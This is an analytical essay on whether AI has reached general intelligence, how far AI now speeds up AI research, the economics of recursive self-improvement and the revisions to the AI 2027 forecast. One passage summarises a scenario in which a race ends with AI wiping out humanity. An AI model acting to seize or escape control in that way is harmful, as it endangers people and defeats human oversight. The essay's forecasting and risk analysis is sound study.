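If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors cannot be corrected. If it applied to the Riemann proof, even one fatal error per million lines would have left a chance of less than one in 20 million that all 17 million lines were right. But Lean reports errors, and a model can then fix them. Models trained to reason also catch some of their own mistakes without such help. LeCun's formula still applies to work in which nobody notices an error until it is too late, as in some of Epoch's tests on office tasks.

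His other argument is that text contains too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second. By this count, the child has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. But most of the child's data concerns how objects move, fall and respond to touch, which people seldom write down.

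LeCun therefore wants AI to learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the consequences of actions. His design converts video into a more abstract description and predicts the next description rather than every pixel, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable and unimportant. A machine could then plan by trying out actions in the simulation before carrying them out.

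The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the stronger versions of this view. Astra wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in its own compact notation, tracked where things were, and planned sequences of moves. That is a world model in a useful sense, although a very small one. When ARC Prize let it run its own code, it built a separate program for each part of a maze game, including one to predict how patrols would move, and compared the predictions with what happened.

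LeCun's case is still stronger for the physical world. The best result on one robotics benchmark, Ember-0, was only 41% in November, although that was up from 20% before GPT-6.2 Astra. The models he criticised now also learn from images and the results of their own actions, not just from text, so if one reaches human level, he could reasonably say that it was no longer just a language model. His prediction would be easier to test if he and his opponents agreed in advance on what counts as a language model.

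### Opinion before and after the 2026 results

The same ambiguity affects the most-quoted survey on the subject. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the answers of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, unlike those in surveys that collect predicted dates. Respondents could decide for themselves whether current approaches included reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which had been in commercial products for only a few months.

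The respondents answered before GPT-5 and the Remote Labor Index, and more than a year and a half before the Riemann proof. They may still be right, since the best models still fail most of the index's projects and lack durable memory of the human kind. But a respondent who doubted that AI could work out unfamiliar games or do original mathematics no longer has that reason for doubt. Most of the relevant evidence appeared after the poll, so the 76% may not reflect what experts think now.

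Others believe that AGI has already arrived. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen of the University of California, San Diego, and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They reason that we call people intelligent without expecting them to be perfect or know every subject, so it is unfair to require this of a machine. They also see no reason why a general intelligence should have to learn as people do or have a body. They would judge a machine as people judge one another, by whether it shows a broad range of abilities at sufficient depth.

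Chen and his co-authors are right that many objections hold AI to a standard that no human meets, but requiring durable memory does not, because nearly every adult has it. A model with one such gap fails Burnell and colleagues' test of ten faculties, while Chen and his co-authors let strength in some areas make up for weakness in others. The two groups could therefore agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

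Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called GPT-6 Astra AGI, and had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* contrasts him with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour". Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train these models, so Huang's opinion adds little to the evidence.

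Gary Marcus holds the opposite view and has bet on it. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. In August 2026, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if Astra could do even five. One of the ten, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, now looks well within reach after Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Another is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on that task. It is better evidence than Tom's Hardware's report that Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in a few hours, because Portal came out in 2007 and many solutions are online. The list also includes writing books good enough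 for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, which no program can score.

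## AI that speeds up AI research

How soon AI gains durable memory or better judgement depends partly on the pace of AI research, some of which AI already does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the stage at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached this stage. If it did, each generation of systems might build the next one faster, and forecasts based on past progress could be much too slow.

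### Good's argument and a simple model

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the machine's ability, progress slows even when machines do all the work.

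A short formula makes the condition exact. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computation it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so S doubled about every nine months. Let R be the amount of research. Then

growth rate of S = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>−β</sup>

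where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because a thousand more researchers will partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the simplest assumption is that R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S<sup>λ−β</sup>, and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

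Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of S takes a year. If λ is 0.6, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4, the next doubling takes about 7% more time.

| Doubling of S | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Third | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
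| Tenth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

With λ at 0.6, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. Mathematically, this is an intelligence explosion, but it would not be sudden, and a real one would reach some limit first. With λ at 1, infinitely many doublings would take less than three and a half years. Even with λ at 0.4, software improves a thousandfold in 14 years, so AI could progress a great deal without an explosion.

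### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats software progress as proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power for research<sup>0.45</sup>

A company can copy an AI researcher in minutes but needs years to build a new data centre, so AI labour could grow faster than the supply of chips. If AI labour grows in proportion to S but the company gets no more chips, the effective λ falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.33. That is well below a β of 0.5, so progress slows instead of accelerating.

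Work that only people can do has a similar effect. If people must still do a fifth of the research at the old speed, the whole process can run at most five times as fast, however fast the AI is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that gains in efficiency do not make up for a lack of capability, or the reverse. More efficient AI gets more work out of the same chips, but the tasks it cannot do eventually limit the overall speed. More capable AI can take over those tasks, but a fixed stock of chips must then be divided among more tasks.

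Cunningham and colleagues list data and the computing power for training as further possible bottlenecks. They also note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more computing power, which a shortage of electricity or capital could limit.

### Thorstad's objections

In his 2024 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to surpass people by orders of magnitude. Growth of that kind is very rare, so he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict it. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits will constrain hardware.

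His main example of ideas becoming harder to find is a calculation by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But in the formula above, this figure favours the other side. Chip density rose about a millionfold over four decades while its growth rate stayed roughly constant. For that to happen, 18<sup>λ</sup> must equal 1,000,000<sup>β</sup>, which makes β only about a fifth of λ. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, progress would have accelerated enormously.

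The number of researchers could not grow like that, because people designed the chips. Thorstad's objection about slow steps is therefore the more serious one. The objection is, in effect, that R will not rise in proportion to S, and the shortage of chips for experiments is a plausible reason.

He also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in things like chess ratings and weather forecasts. How much a linear gain matters depends on the scale, because models only a few points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index can differ greatly in how much work they finish. Physical limits apply more directly to chips than to software, and machines could still overtake people before those limits end an intelligence explosion.

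Thorstad wrote before anyone had measured how much AI speeds up AI research. His demand for strong evidence was reasonable then, and some evidence now exists.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR, a non-profit, relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

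METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

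Perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research, though METR stresses that this share is very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, so AI alone would have raised the rate to

1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72

or about 1.7 times. The two ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not very confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The result surprised many people, including some at METR, who had expected diminishing returns to prevent a clear acceleration. Several forecasters moved their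 predicted dates earlier.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

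METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own estimate of 1.7 times, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

There are also two reasons why 1.9 may be too high. The AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which is where AI has been improving fastest. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, which METR used as its baseline, may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher, the acceleration is 1.6 times rather than 1.9. But METR notes that the AECI has sometimes understated practical gains and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

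Karthik Tadepalli questions METR's 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause, but companies also use chips to run experiments. Tadepalli reasons that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy them more computing power as well. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share below 50%. A rough calculation with Greenblatt's exponents gives a similar result. If labour and computing power rise together, labour accounts for 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI alone would then have raised the rate of progress by a factor of about 1.4.

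Even if AI led to the purchases, the extra chips have to be paid for and supplied, so they are not part of a loop that can run on software alone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a similar explanation from OpenAI, which says its models' ability to predict text improved much faster in 2026 mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly because of automation.

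People also remain in charge of the research at Anthropic. Staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting them, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs, though, that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

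### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure than METR. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what they had reported a few months earlier. If they were right, software progress would be 3.9 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, even without extra chips for experiments. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

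There was a similar gap in the spring, when the reported productivity gain was fourfold. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the true gain in labour was about 1.55 times. By the same formula, that would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The best evidence against relying on self-reported speedups from AI is a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (METR, 2025).

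The developers may have misjudged AI's effect on their speed because waiting for an AI and correcting its output feels easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. The measured slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on familiar projects, so it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The finding about perception is harder to dismiss, because these were skilled people judging their own work immediately after doing it, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

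METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable answer from it. By then, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. This probably makes the measured benefit too small, METR (2026) says, because the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR could not tell how long any one task had taken. METR believes that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

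Counting output instead of asking people has its own problems. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, agrees that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the economic models he tried imply that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done. That condition is hard to meet, as the bloated first version of Alpöge's Riemann proof shows.

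### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often an agent finishes a research task without help. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore below four hours on OpenAI's own research. In February, METR had estimated that length at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's test tasks.

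Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves OpenAI's models to users. This limits the overall gain, because people have to spend a growing share of their time on the work agents do badly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August.

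As with freelance projects, people have to check every result, so agents with a 46% success rate save less work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If researchers mostly hand over the tasks that suit agents, the success rate across all research is below 46%.

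Even so, OpenAI's researchers clearly find agents valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used at least $23,000. When the company asked how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. When a separate question asked about their team's computing power, it was 30%. Unlike the spending figures, these answers are self-reports too. OpenAI calls people "central" to its research and is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

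### Choosing which experiments to run

If AI research is limited by computing power for experiments, an AI that chose experiments well could make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers call this skill taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from programming skill by splitting the work between two AI models. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The other model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the process repeats until the run has used 40 hours of chip time.

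Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no company can train on them, but they published one task that they decided not to use. In it, the Researcher has about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including German and Zulu, and must pick the 500 million that will best train a small language model.

For comparison, 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford did the tasks under the same conditions. At least two attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model's score is the expert's chip time divided by its own, so if the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and the model needed 20, the model scores 2.

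Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since.

The quality of the final results, however, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both figures come from the same runs, and they can differ because small improvements late in a run take many hours of chip time, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the experts' final result much sooner. This progress saves a lot of computing power but has not yet produced much better AI.

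Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the published literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human submissions contained nothing newly invented either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time to invent something. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar weakness in Epoch AI's office tasks, where it mistook a faulty set-up for a finding.

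The tasks are also tidier than research at an AI company. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few for statistical significance. TasteVal also doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested a different part of this judgement. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them before anyone ran them. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. But each model's top-ranked experiment was not measurably better than the first one it had written down, so the models showed little ability to tell which of their ideas to try. In TasteVal, models could learn from each result before choosing again, which may explain why they did so much better there.

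### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Faster progress amounts to an intelligence explosion only if it is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue with all outside inputs held fixed. So far, Anthropic's spending and computing power have been growing too. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual figure since coding agents appeared is about 9%. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one, so the shortfall is large, although they see signs that the effect has been getting stronger.

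The 9% estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work, and METR's trial gives good reason to distrust such reports. It also leaves out improvements in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that scores on TasteVal double with every 4.6 points on the index. If real research followed the same pattern and AI did all of it, progress would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the same rate raises the probability from 51% to 88% that better taste alone sets off an explosion.

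Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that AI does all the research. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only for the more optimistic half of those values. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, it does not sustain itself at all. Anthropic and OpenAI both still depend on human researchers, so the loop is probably not self-sustaining in December 2026. But ten years is a long time at the present rate of change, and the evidence does not rule out a self-sustaining loop by 2036.

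Better data could quickly reduce this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets between people and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. METR saw figures on algorithms and staffing at Anthropic, but the public version of its report omits most of the evidence it relied on.

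## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Forecasting when AI will take over its own development requires guessing at numbers that companies keep private. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents such guesses as a month-by-month story in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, has since graded the story against events and changed its forecast dates several times, leaving an unusually detailed record to check.

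### The scenario and its milestones

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models Agent-1 to Agent-5 do more and more of its AI research. In one ending, a race with China continues until AI wipes out humanity. In the other, development slows down and the outcome is more hopeful. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

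The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date more likely than not. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other team members had later ones. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four-fifths of plausible futures would be slower.

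*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the dates for the later milestones. For each milestone, it estimates how much AI would speed up software research and how long people would need to reach the next one without AI.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of software research | Time to the next milestone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
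| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

Nineteen years of work takes about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. Because the speed rises during the work, the median in AI 2027's simulation was four months. These inputs are very uncertain. For the step estimated at 95 years, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

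The group now uses slightly different milestones:

- An automated coder is good enough that a company would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
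- Superintelligence exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### How the first model turned measurements into dates

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025, the best model had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Eli Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, though his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Reaching ten working years would take about 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is 73 months, which gives an arrival date of spring 2031.

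Lifland also gave a 45% chance to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. His reason was that people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. On this curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) / 0.1 months

which is 37 months for 16.3 doublings, ending in spring 2028. The full simulation made further adjustments, such as for AI speeding up research, and gave a median of 2027.

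Critics focused on this curve, with good reason. The formula never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028. If the best AI in March 2025 could manage only 15-second tasks, the forecast date for the superhuman coder would be more than two years later with constant doubling times, but less than four months later with shrinking ones. So on the faster curve, METR's measurement of what AI could do hardly affects the date.

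In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project tells its pseudonymous critic that it never asked people to trust the model completely, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That is a reasonable defence of building a model, but in this model an intuition about long tasks could matter more than the data.

The code also contained an error that made AI's help with research grow too quickly. In one example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have made progress 1.87 times as fast, but the program calculated 3.06. The error made the median about nine months too early. Lifland had already moved the median of the time-horizon method from 2027 to 2029 in May 2025, in response to feedback.

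Three of the project's own forecasters, from the company FutureSearch, were more doubtful from the start and gave a combined median of 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains their view that an AI could top a benchmark of eight-hour coding tasks and still be far from doing all the coding at a leading company, 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The gap between benchmark scores and usable work in 2026 supports their view.

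### Later dates in December 2025

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a new model with three stages. The first extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then simulates when a company will have that much. The second covers the time until AI also matches the best human researcher's taste in experiments. The third covers AI improving itself after that. Running the simulation many times with different assumptions gives a range of dates.

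Under Lifland's central assumptions, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. The limited supply of chips for experiments added about a year, and slower growth in computing power and staff added about another. Updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons would grow, added the remaining year. The authors acknowledge that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

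Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder became 2030, and Lifland's mid-2032. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the new date for superintelligence as 2034, which is seven years later than in the scenario but still near-term.

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. At the original 65%, that would take 49 months and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the date to mid-2030.

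The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the forecast's published graph, which contained an error.

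AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. This lag matters more than the revenue figure because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

By August the group estimated the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It also judged the section on mid-2026 to be less accurate than the section before it. For example, China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

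### Marcus's longshots

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argues that the story is closer to a thriller than a forecast because it needs many unlikely things to happen on time. He supposes that there are eight, each with an independent 5% chance, which gives

0.05<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.00000000004

This is a good argument against expecting the whole story to come true, but a poor way to estimate when AI might reach the milestones. The steps are not independent, because an AI that can do all of a company's coding makes the next research advance more likely. If each step had a 90% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all eight happening would be 43%. Superintelligence could also arrive without most of the political events in the story.

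He also predicted that a missed step would delay every later one, and that the scenario was probably too early by "years if not decades". He was right that AI would not be very good at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. The February grading, which implied a delay of up to about two and a half years, also fits the lower end of his estimate. But the group's latest dates for a SAR are again in 2027, as in the scenario.

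He also objects that the story names advances without explaining how anyone would make them. For example, in the story Agent-2 learns continuously from January 2027. In December 2025, Kokotajlo agreed that continual learning and learning from less data were plausible obstacles. But he replied that AI might use very large files of notes and frequent retraining to automate its own research without solving either problem, and then help solve them. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this reply, but only for short games.

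### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the forecast dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. After METR published a new task set and results for newer models, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

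In the METR research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticised the group's model for relying too heavily on time horizons and suggested using direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work instead.

The group's next update did this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define U as the factor by which AI speeds up coding and assume that the gain, U − 1, doubles at a steady rate. The number of doublings left before an automated coder is

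log<sub>2</sub>((U<sub>coder</sub> − 1) / (U<sub>now</sub> − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain over unaided coding doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. Reaching that level would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure.

| Present speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
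|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR trial | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's central estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue to a level that might correspond to an automated coder. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. However, he chose all three sets of inputs, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The methods' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be.

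Kokotajlo's August median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November 2026 update

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic led to the largest change. The group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this speedup five months ahead of the original scenario.

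All of them now expect a SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for a SAR had been about 2030. The group used several methods:

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulated runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
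| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods rely on Anthropic's figures, so an error in those figures or in METR's reading of them could affect all of these methods. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much". If the speed-up from AI is closer to 1.4, as Tadepalli's argument implies, the case for 2027 is weaker.

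The February 2027 date is the least convincing because it comes from the few simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, in a model that had just failed to predict that estimate. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

On 18 November, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks the group should have changed its dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. But METR's trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, so it was sensible to want better evidence than company statements.

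### Good updating or a weak model

Frequent revision is consistent with good forecasting if each change responds to new evidence and the forecaster could not have predicted its direction. If Lifland had expected in December that he would soon move his date earlier, he should have moved it then. The group meets this standard fairly well, because it moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

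In December 2025, Kokotajlo also wrote down what would change his mind. He said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026, or continued rapid progress on benchmarks, would point to earlier dates, and that revenue growth of twofold or less would point to later ones. He thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Progress sped up instead, and he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would.

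The model has a weaker record than the forecasters. One outcome given a 4% chance would be unremarkable among dozens of predictions, but this one concerned AI's effect on AI research, which the model was mainly built to predict. The largest revision in 2025 came from correcting the model, and the largest in 2026 came from a measurement to which it had assigned a very low probability. Its wide ranges also make it hard to prove wrong. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to at least 2070, so until 2070 only an arrival before June 2027 could fall outside it.

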